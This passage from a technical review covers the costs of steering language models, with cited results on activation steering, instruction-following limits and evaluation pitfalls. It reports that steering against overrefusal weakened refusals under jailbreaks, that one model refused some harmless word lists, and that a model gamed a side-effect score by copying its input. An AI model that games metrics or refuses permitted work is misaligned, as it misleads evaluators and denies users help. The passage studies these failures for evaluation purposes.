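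Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the point the user asked for and $\hat z$ the point the model reached. The steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z\rVert$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. With $d = z^* - z_0$ for the requested movement and $e = z^* - \hat z$ for the error, the two parts are

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e\cdot d|}{\lVert d\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0\rVert}$$

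where $e_\perp$ is what remains of $e$ after removing the part along $d$. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested movement. Orthogonality is the unrequested movement as a share of all the movement that took place.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. A user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and says nothing about formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, out of a total movement of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.71.

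Real models did about as badly. Across 2,048 requests, the median orthogonality of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.718, the best in its family. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 made the model better at judging how far to move the requested attribute, reducing median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but it hardly reduced unrequested changes to other attributes. Difficulty and formality often rise together in ordinary writing, and Llama-3.3-70B had a higher median error when asked to move them in opposite directions (0.535) than in the same direction (0.404). These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

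The median miscalibration of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt included specific directions and omitted an instruction to leave everything else alone, but orthogonality, the measure of unrequested movement, stayed high under every prompt. Best-of-N sampling, which kept the attempt with the lowest steering error, did reduce unrequested movement. With four attempts per request, the 8B model had a lower median steering error than GPT-4.1 had with one (0.404 against 0.429). Beyond four attempts, each doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031.

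Chang and colleagues also retrained the 8B model by reinforcement learning, which goes beyond an instruction layer but exposed a flaw that any measure of side effects can have. A model can score perfectly by changing nothing. Before training, the model had copied the source text word for word in 13% of cases, and a copy contains no unrequested movement. Training the model only to avoid unrequested movement cut mean orthogonality from 0.147 to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463. A side-effect score therefore means little unless the behavioural effect is reported with it.

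### Outputs a model can produce but users cannot reach

When steering falls short, the model may be unable to produce the desired output, or it may be able to produce it but hard to guide there. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let $r^*$ be the value to the user of the best conceivable output, $r_m^*$ the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r$ the value of what the user actually gets. Then

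$$r^* - r = \underbrace{(r^* - r_m^*)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_m^* - r)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Measuring the second gap normally requires knowing the best output a model could produce, which is rarely possible. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by taking an output from the model and asking people to steer the model back to it. Because the model can produce that output, any shortfall comes from the steering.

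In one experiment, five language models each rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. Sixty-two participants saw an original headline and its rewritten version, which was the goal, and had five attempts to prompt the model to produce that goal. There were 118 goals in all. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline, which kept them from dictating the answer. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with the results.

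The raters were very satisfied only about 18% of the time, and the average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4. Practice did not help either, since raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance. The ban on words from the goal probably made the task harder than everyday prompting, so the 18% figure does not show how often users in general get what they want. The lack of improvement is more informative because the ban applied equally to all five attempts.

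As a control in the same paper's larger study of image generators, Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or the resulting image. From first attempt to best, these blind rewrites improved results 52% as much as users did in the same number of attempts. A deployer who keeps the best of twenty system prompts will also see some improvement from luck, which they could estimate by trying twenty random rewordings of the first prompt.

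A measured steerability budget therefore covers only the settings someone has tried. The gains from best-of-N sampling suggest that better settings may exist, but a deployer can use only those that a search has found.

### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which steering changes only what it was meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide it into three kinds:

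- General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities, such as knowledge and mathematics.
- Control specificity concerns behaviour closely related to the target, which should stay the same.
- Robustness specificity concerns whether that related behaviour also holds up under unusual or adversarial inputs.

Their main example is overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests. The related behaviour it should preserve is refusing harmful requests. The robustness test combines harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

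Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four open models. The table shows their results for averaged-difference vectors, as percentage-point changes from the unsteered model. Safety is the share of responses that a separate safety model did not score as harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
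| Llama-3.1-8B | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +32 | +1 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +18 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

Safety under jailbreaks (the last column) fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points, even though the steering examples included refusals of harmful requests. Someone who had tested only knowledge, maths and plain harmful requests would have missed most of the damage.

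The small changes for plain requests partly reflect how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. They picked the value that maximized the difference between compliance with harmless-but-suspicious requests and compliance with harmful ones. This procedure favored settings that preserved refusals of plain harmful requests and did not account for robustness. Deployers who use a test to choose the steering strength should expect the model to look better on that test than on others.

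Without steering, Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, mostly because it did not follow the answer format that the scoring required. A score of zero cannot fall, so the zero change in the table does not show whether steering harmed Gemma's maths. When Goyal and Daumé graded the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered versions performed comparably. They also report that most changes in general ability, including Llama's seven-point drop on MMLU, were not statistically significant. This means the data could not rule out zero change, but it does not establish that the loss is below a limit of three points.

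The paper's text reports drops in safety as relative percentages, so a drop from 0.55 to 0.25 appears as 55% rather than 30 percentage points. The capability limit ε, however, is in percentage points.

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern in a second experiment, which involved no attacks. They steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. If a passage names a different winner of the 1994 American college basketball championship, the model should name that winner too. The steering worked in every case, and accuracy without a passage changed by no more than seven points. But when they supplied related passages that didn't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points across all models and methods. With an averaged-difference vector, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 25% to 4%. The models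 had become more likely to use any passage they received, whether or not it answered the question.

### Side effects outside the usual exams

Knowledge and maths are convenient to test, but users also notice many other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as concision and showing initiative, in three open models. They steered roughly 50 of them one at a time and had a judge model score every answer on all 67 from 1 to 4.

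In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other, which amounts to about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the scale over the usable range of strengths. Random steering directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the effects. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine.

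Many of the side effects followed one pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, and a deployer can detect a good part of it by tracking how much the model explains. But about half of the significant connections remained after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern, and those require separate tests.

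A test can reveal a side effect only if its prompts can elicit it. Maths problems, for example, would not show that a support assistant had become less patient. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including coding problems, ambiguous requests, messages from angry customers and borderline safety questions.

Evaluations should test safety separately, even when the target behaviour is unrelated to it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the target behaviour.

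An average over all answers can also hide what changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering against social stereotypes. In models with only basic pretraining, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended, but in models with further training it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. This difference appeared in separate counts of each type of output but not in a summary bias score.

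### Comparing losses at equal effect

Deployers often quantize a model, storing its weights with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. Bhandari and Wade tested whether steering reduces task performance more in quantized models by comparing them with unquantized models at settings where steering had the same intended effect.

The method has three steps. First, vary α on the 16-bit model and measure the behavioural effect at each value. Second, choose a level of effect, normally half of the largest effect observed. Third, find the multiplier $\alpha^*$ at which each version of the model reaches that level, and calculate

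$$\text{cost} = \text{capability}(0) - \text{capability}(\alpha^*)$$

Each version has its own baseline, so the cost covers steering alone.

#### An exam that barely responded

Bhandari and Wade originally planned to measure capability with MMLU, but accuracy stayed flat across the whole range of α. This was because they applied their steering vector only at the last position of the text, so it acts just once in a multiple-choice exam scored from a single pass. When a model writes a long answer, each new token becomes the last position and the vector acts repeatedly. The flat MMLU accuracy therefore doesn't show that steering is harmless when the model writes long answers.

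To check, they steered all positions instead, and MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. MMLU could therefore detect damage from steering at all positions, but not from the intervention they were studying.

Steering at a single position can change a model's multiple-choice answers. Gao and colleagues steered only the position before the answer, and their vectors considerably shifted which letter the model preferred. The effect on exam answers depends on the vector as well as the position, so the deployer has to test for it.

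An exam can also fail to measure the effects of the other ways of steering. Testing software may replace the deployer's system prompt with its own. Best-of-N sampling selects among finished answers, so an exam scored directly from the model's logits will give the same score for any N.

Bhandari and Wade switched to GSM8K, with 200 problems per condition and written solutions of up to 512 tokens. They then found that the program that extracted final answers missed some correct ones, such as a bare number at the end of the text. Fixing it changed 1,644 answers from wrong to right across the sentiment experiments. One set of Llama runs had appeared to exceed the performance loss allowed by the study's rules only because of this error. Steering can change how a model lays out its answer, and if the extraction program doesn't recognise the new layout, it will mark correct answers wrong and the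 model will seem to have lost ability.

#### Results for compressed models

With the corrected scores, steering sentiment lowered the 16-bit models' GSM8K accuracy by between two and five points. The next table gives the additional drop in the compressed versions, in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals. A negative figure means that steering lowered accuracy less than it did in the 16-bit model.

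| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Before collecting the data, Bhandari and Wade decided to treat two losses as equivalent if the whole interval lay within three points of zero. The combined 8-bit result meets that standard, but the 4-bit result and every individual model's result do not.

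Compressing Mistral to 4 bits reduced its unsteered accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1%. Steering then caused eight points less capability loss than in the uncompressed model, but the compressed model also had less accuracy to lose. Capability loss is measured against the unsteered version of the same model, so it excludes the 19 points lost to compression. A deployer who compresses and steers a model in one release should also compare the result with the uncompressed, unsteered model.

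The study provides little evidence about strong steering because its rules called for a weaker effect level, at 40% or 30% of the largest effect, whenever a level lowered the 16-bit model's score by ten points or more. The losses are therefore small partly because of how the levels were selected.

#### Runaway and empty answers

The method itself broke down on the second target, the length of the model's reasoning. Steering Qwen towards longer answers gradually raised the median length from 203 tokens at α = 0 to 258 at α = 40. Beyond that, answers ran on until they hit the 2,048-token limit or began to repeat themselves. Steering towards shorter answers shortened them by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output suddenly became empty. Steering worked reliably only for α between about −6 and +8 on Llama, and between −4 and +4 on Mistral. Compression made little difference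 to the α at which outputs collapsed.

Bhandari and Wade recorded a length of zero when every answer failed. In three of the four models, the method treated that zero as the largest effect, so the halfway level fell between working answers and broken ones. Steering appeared to lower scores by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers had failed near the chosen setting and by 53 points where at least 30% had failed, because the comparison was measuring the collapse of the answers.

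The corrected rule excludes every setting at which more than 10% of answers fail, then finds the largest effect among the rest. Under this rule, steering toward longer answers lowered the capability scores of the 16-bit versions of all four models by between 0.6 and 2.3 points, although Llama's 8-bit version lost 23 points on average, with very large variation between runs. These figures are approximate because the capability tests used settings chosen under the old rule. In any matched-effect comparison, the effect level should be chosen only after removing the settings at which the model has stopped producing usable text.

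### A checklist of tests

- Run each test with and without the instruction layer on the same questions, and confirm that the layer is active during the test. Report the unsteered scores.
- For the target behaviour, use prompts on which it should change and related prompts on which it should not. For sycophancy, that means users who are wrong, users who are right and users who express no opinion.
- For knowledge, shuffle the answer letters. If steering acts only while the model writes, ask for written answers instead.
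- For reasoning, use problems that require a long written solution. Count unfinished answers as wrong, and read a sample of the answers that the scoring program rejected.
- For instruction following, set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a file format, and measure attributes that the instructions did not mention.
- For fluency, score coherence separately from the target behaviour, and count empty, repetitive and unfinished answers. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, is unreliable on its own.
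- For safety, report three rates separately: refusals of harmful requests, refusals of the same requests under jailbreaks, and answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous.
- Check that each unsteered score has room to fall. A model that starts at 0%, or at chance level on a multiple-choice exam, cannot show a loss.
- Include one deliberately excessive setting as a positive control. For activation steering, raise α until the text visibly breaks down, or steer every position as Bhandari and Wade did. For decoding-time control, use an extreme guidance weight. For prompts, add an instruction that should ruin the task, such as limiting every maths solution to three words. If the score does not fall, replace the test.

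A test that passes the positive control can detect severe damage but may miss a small loss. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error of a single score is about two points, so checking a three-point limit on the loss requires either more questions or a comparison of answers to the same questions with and without steering.

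## What instructions in the prompt cost

An instruction changes what the model is told to do and makes the prompt longer. Either change could lower the model's accuracy, so comparing scores with and without the instruction does not show which one did. To separate the two effects, the tester gives the model each question three times: alone, with the instruction, and with neutral text of the same length in the instruction's place.

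Suppose an assistant answers 80% of exam questions correctly with no system prompt, 79% with a paragraph of neutral text, and 76.5% with a paragraph telling it not to agree with users' mistakes. (These figures are invented.) The instruction lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, one from its length and 2.5 from its content. A deployer who will accept a loss of at most three points should use the total, because adding the instruction also lengthens the prompt. The breakdown is useful for revising the instruction. Shortening it would recover about one point at best, so recovering most of the loss would require different wording.

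Text that lengthens a prompt without otherwise affecting accuracy is hard to find. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) cites earlier research in which a single irrelevant sentence substantially lowered accuracy. Restating the question in more words avoids that distraction, but the new wording may be clearer or more confusing than the original. Testing both irrelevant text and a longer restatement gives a range for the effect of length on accuracy.

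Comparisons without a neutral-text run are more common. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models standard test questions with and without a formatting rule, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
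| Multiple choice (MMLU) | −5.7 | −9.4 | −9.8 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | −7.4 | −3.4 | −11.1 |

The rules hardly affected recall but lowered the other scores by 3 to 11 points. Part of that drop may be scoring error, because the arithmetic checker uses the last number in the response, and a required postscript could contain a different number. Mittal also reports a larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but the 93% is for one arithmetic problem without a rule and the 27% is for three problems with a rule. There is no score for three problems without a rule, so it is unclear how much of the drop the rule caused.

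### Constraints the model already satisfied

A formatting rule might lower accuracy just because it prevents the model from solving the problem in its usual way. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* by using only constraints that the model's own correct answer had already met.

They first ran each model on a set of tasks and kept the ones it solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints, covering its length, keywords, method, style and structure. Scripts extracted countable properties, such as the number of sentences, and a language model described the rest. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the original answers. Qi and colleagues then added the five constraints to the task in random order and ran the model again. The result is the SustainScore:

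$$\text{SustainScore} = \frac{\text{tasks solved both without and with the constraints}}{\text{tasks solved without the constraints}}$$

The study tested 21 models on 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and just over 300 coding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average SustainScore, 91.4%, with 96.7% on maths, 85.0% on the multi-fact questions and 92.6% on code. The lowest average was 64.1%, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, but its SustainScore on code was only 50.8%.

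Some failures were plain reasoning errors. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed constraints on sentence count and style and correctly worked out that Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46, but then added them up to 86 instead of 122. Others look more like misunderstandings. One constraint required the word "close" in function or variable names. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it in the function name, which the task had already specified, so the solution failed even though its logic was correct.

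SustainScore leaves out the tasks that the model failed at first, so it does not measure the overall loss of capability. On the multi-fact questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.1% without the constraints. With them, it failed 15% of the questions it had solved, a loss of 6.8 points of accuracy. If the constraints had also helped it solve a tenth of the questions it had missed, it would have gained back 5.5 points. To count such gains, a deployer should run the whole test with and without the constraints.

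Another problem with starting from solved tasks is that some will be borderline, so almost any change to the prompt will turn a few correct answers into wrong ones. Qi and colleagues' length control gives an idea of how many. They reworded each maths problem to the length of its constrained version without adding any requirements. The table shows the percentage of problems each model still solved.

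| Model | Longer wording | Five constraints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

On average, the models lost 10.6% of their solved problems with the constraints and 5.4% with longer wording that added no constraint. Qi and colleagues call the second drop negligible, but it is about half the size of the first, so about half of the apparent damage also occurs without any constraint. The other half is evidence that the constraints themselves interfere with the task. The control covers only maths, so we don't know how much of the larger losses on code come from the constraints.

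They also varied the number of constraints, requiring between 1 and 16 keywords in the maths answers of eight models. On average, the models met about 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only about 84% of the problems they had previously solved. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords. Measuring compliance alone would not have shown how many of these problems the models now got wrong.

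### Does attention explain the loss?

Qi and colleagues suggest that constraints draw too much of the model's attention away from the problem. For each generated token, they find the smallest set of earlier tokens that receives half of the attention. Their score is the constraints' share of that set divided by the constraints' share of the whole text, so constraints that make up 30% of the set and 20% of the text score 1.5. Across seven models, failed maths answers had higher scores than successful ones, and the difference grew towards the end of the answer.

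This correlation doesn't establish that attention to the constraints causes the failures. A model may attend more to the constraints because it is already failing to solve the problem, or harder problems may produce both the failures and the high scores. The intervention described earlier gives some support for a causal link, because response quality fell when Miehling and colleagues made a model attend more to its instructions. That shows extra attention can do harm, but not that ordinary constraints attract enough attention to do so. A direct test would reduce attention to the constraints in failed cases and check whether the model recovers the right answer, with an equal reduction on other tokens as a control.

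With constraints added to the prompt, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B still solved 95.8% of the maths problems it had solved without them, compared with 92.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model. But it scored only 52.8% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87.4%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B may have kept its accuracy partly by ignoring the constraints, so a SustainScore should be reported with a compliance score.

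### Breaking a rule and failing the task

Whether an answer is correct is separate from whether it follows the prompt's rules. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a formatting rule. With the rule, 70 answers are correct and follow it, 6 are correct but break it, 19 are wrong but follow it, and 5 are wrong and break it. Accuracy is now 76%, a capability loss of four points, and compliance is 89%. A deployer whose software needs correct answers in the right format can use only 70 of them.

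*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow several rules at once. In one half of the benchmark, a user introduces up to three formatting rules over a conversation of four to ten turns, and programs check whether the final answer obeys all of them. Averaged over 14 models, 33.4% of answers passed with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each added rule reduced the pass rate to about 61% of its previous value. However, models satisfied individual rules at least as often when there were more of them.

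Multiplication explains how both can be true. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability $q$, and failures are independent, it satisfies all $k$ with probability $q^k$:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | One constraint | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 40% | 40% | 6% | 0.4% |

Real models do somewhat better than this. Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the constraints in three-constraint tasks, so its pass rate would be 7.6% if failures were independent, but its actual rate was 15.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to failures clustering in the same difficult tasks. The programmatic tests stop at three constraints, but if the 61% ratio continued to hold, about 3% of answers would pass with six.

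That estimate applies to unusually fussy rules, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the one before. The other half of the benchmark uses requirements more like those in a normal system prompt, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. In tasks with four to six such requirements, models met about 92% of the requirements and passed 72% of the tasks.

Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This filter probably removed more hard cases from the three-constraint tasks than from the single-constraint ones, which may be one reason the individual constraints looked no harder when combined. The combinations that deployers write have not been filtered this way.

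The choice of rules matters as well as their number. In *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time and wrote the right number of bullet points 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts that it would follow all three rules 82% of the time. Adding rules on the number of paragraphs (87%), characters (81%) and sentences (73%) lowers the prediction to 42%, and dropping only the sentence count raises it to 58%. The paper found that the number of instructions alone could predict performance with an error of about 10% in tests with up to ten instructions.

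These pass rates do not measure capability loss, because the tests do not check whether the content is correct. Joint compliance keeps falling with every added rule, but capability loss may level off. In Qi and colleagues' keyword test, the share of maths problems solved levelled off after about five rules. If that holds more widely, a sixth rule mainly raises the risk of broken rules and causes little further loss of correct answers.

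### Reasoning and reminders

Letting a model reason before it answers helps it follow some rules but makes it worse at following others. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval's 541 prompts with thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the overall pass rate by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

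With thinking, compliance rose by 5.3 points for rules that require planning, such as a word count or a number of highlighted sections, but fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. Thinking made some final answers longer and so more likely to contain a stray comma. Among pairs of answers within 20% of each other in length, compliance with the rules about form fell by only 1.8 points.

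Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups partly by how thinking affected Qwen3, so some of the contrast in Qwen3 results from the sorting itself. Applying the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models gives better evidence. Thinking improved compliance with the planning rules by 11 to 20 points in all four and reduced compliance with the exact-form rules by 5 to 10 points.

The reasoning text is also a partial check on the attention explanation. Among the planning rules, reasoning was more relevant to the rule in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a fail than in the cases that passed with and without thinking. Evidently, a model can reason about a rule and still break it. However, relevance of text is not the same as attention, and in these failures the model broke a rule rather than answering wrongly.

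Xu and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning, which raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% but made responses several times as long. The disagreement may come from the rules or from the decoding settings. Senthil Kumar always had the models pick the most likely token. When Xu and colleagues tried that with Qwen3.5 9B in thinking mode, the model got stuck repeating itself on 73% of tasks, so they switched to the recommended settings for their comparison.

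Reminders are an option that does less harm to task performance. Mittal found that models followed a formatting rule 67% to 88% of the time when the prompt added a test question to an existing writing task. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder. But the new prompt also dropped the original writing task, which left the models with less to do, so the improvement can't all be credited to the reminder.

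### From ten instructions to thousands

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when given 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped early and levelled off at a low rate.

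Newer models do far better. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the older models gave curves similar to the original ones, but newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% at up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip.

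The newer models also failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists, and with the longest lists Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost none of the report.

A rule to include a word is easy to obey, and each word needs to appear only once. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested rules that replace one word with another throughout a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, could follow 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

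As rules are added to a prompt, the share of answers that follow every rule falls faster than the average share of rules followed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules. According to Kutomanov, almost no answers from any of the models followed every rule when there were 80. The multiplication rule predicts a similar result. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, only 1.7% of its answers would follow all 80.

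Jaroslawicz and colleagues also checked whether the reports still made sense. Most models' reports did, but those by o3 and o4-mini fell below the acceptable coherence score. When o3 had to include 500 listed words, it wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. But a business report on no particular subject has no correct answer, so this test would miss the kind of errors Qi and colleagues found in maths.

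### Personas and reasoning procedures

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, often in the hope of better answers. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed the claims that 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 made about system-level instructions. Some papers reported that domain-specific instructions raised task accuracy. Others found no measurable effect, and some found that personas lowered performance. One concluded that persona effects "might largely be random". The papers used different models, tasks and wordings, so counting how many reported each result would not settle whether these instructions help. A prompt steerability index cannot settle it either, because it measures whether the model adopted the persona, not whether its accuracy changed.

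Jo's experiments separate the effect of a role from that of instructions about how to reason. Jo asked the model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The reasoning instructions were to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo ran each prompt 20 times unless the table gives a different number.

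| System prompt | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Role | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Role and background profile | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% |
| Role and procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% |
| Role, procedure and profile | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% |
| Role and procedure (100 runs) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% |
| Production prompt containing the procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% or 30%, depending on the profile |

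The procedure made a very large difference, but the role alone had no effect. Jo attributes the gain to the procedure making the model write down the goal before it answers. The 85% score comes from 20 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, but not zero. It is less certain whether the gain extends beyond this one question.

The production prompt came from an interview-coaching product and had grown to more than 60 lines. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first and reason afterwards. In one response the model recommended walking, then correctly noted that the car was needed. Jo's explanation is plausible because a model cannot revise a token it has already written. But the production prompt was also longer, set word limits and cast the model as a job candidate. Jo did not test it with only the answer-first lines removed,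 so the experiment shows that the complete prompt did harm but not which part was responsible. Decoding-time control can also put the answer before the reasoning when it forces the output into a fixed format.

A helpful instruction can hide the harm done by another. Suppose a reasoning procedure adds six points of accuracy and an anti-sycophancy rule removes four. The complete prompt beats the unsteered model by two points, so the deployer may conclude that the rule doesn't reduce accuracy. Removing one instruction at a time from the complete prompt would reveal the four-point loss. The result applies only to that prompt, because instructions interact. In Jo's test, the background profile added 30 points when combined with the role alone, but only 10 when the procedure was also present.

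## What activation steering costs

The multiplier on a steering vector can take any value, unlike a prompt, which changes in steps, so we can plot performance loss as a curve. For small multipliers, the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to the multiplier, while the loss on other tasks grows with its square. Doubling a small multiplier therefore doubles the effect and quadruples a loss that was tiny. At larger multipliers, neither pattern holds.

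### Linear gain, quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive both halves of this pattern in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They multiply vectors of length 1 by a strength $r$ and add them at several layers. An answer scores +1 if it shows the wanted behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, so the average score $B$ is the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one.

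Their first theorem puts a floor under $B$:

$$B(r) \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda\, r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

Here $B_0$ is the unsteered score, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The factor $\lambda$ is the distance the final hidden state moves per unit of steering strength. The margin $\Delta$ is the smallest rise in any wanted answer's logit, relative to any unwanted answer's, per unit of that movement.

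In the Australia example, "No" is the wanted answer and has a probability of 27%, so $B_0$ = 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. The logit of "No" is 1 below that of "Yes". With only two answers, $B$ always equals the tanh of half the logit gap. If each unit of steering adds 0.5 to the gap in favour of "No", then $r = 2$ closes the gap and gives $B = 0$, while $r = 4$ gives $B = 0.46$. The middle of the tanh curve is nearly straight, so the gain is roughly linear there. The example also shows that the formula needs a factor of one half. The proof ends with $\Delta\lambda/2$, but the theorem as stated has $\Delta\lambda$.

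The theorem assumes that the final hidden state moves in proportion to $r$ and that this movement favours every wanted answer over every unwanted one. Wolf and colleagues relax the second assumption to allow some misclassified answers, as long as the model rarely gives them, but the theorem then holds only up to a certain steering strength.

The second theorem puts a ceiling on the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly:

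$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + c\,(1-P_0)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa^2 r^2\right)}$$

$P_0$ is the unsteered probability, $\kappa$ measures how much noise a unit of steering adds to the logits, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the ceiling is looser. This theorem also assumes that the hidden state moves in proportion to $r$ and that the movement is random with respect to which answer is right, so that it raises some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers others.

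These random shifts don't cancel, because softmax exponentiates the logits. If two wrong answers are equally likely, and one's logit rises by 0.5 while the other's falls by 0.5, their weights are multiplied by 1.65 and 0.61. The average is 1.13, so their combined weight grows by 13%. With shifts of 1, it grows by 54%, about four times as much.

A simple consequence follows for the steerability budget. If the effect is $g\,r$ and the loss is $k\,r^2$, then the strongest setting within a capability limit ε is $r = \sqrt{\varepsilon/k}$, and

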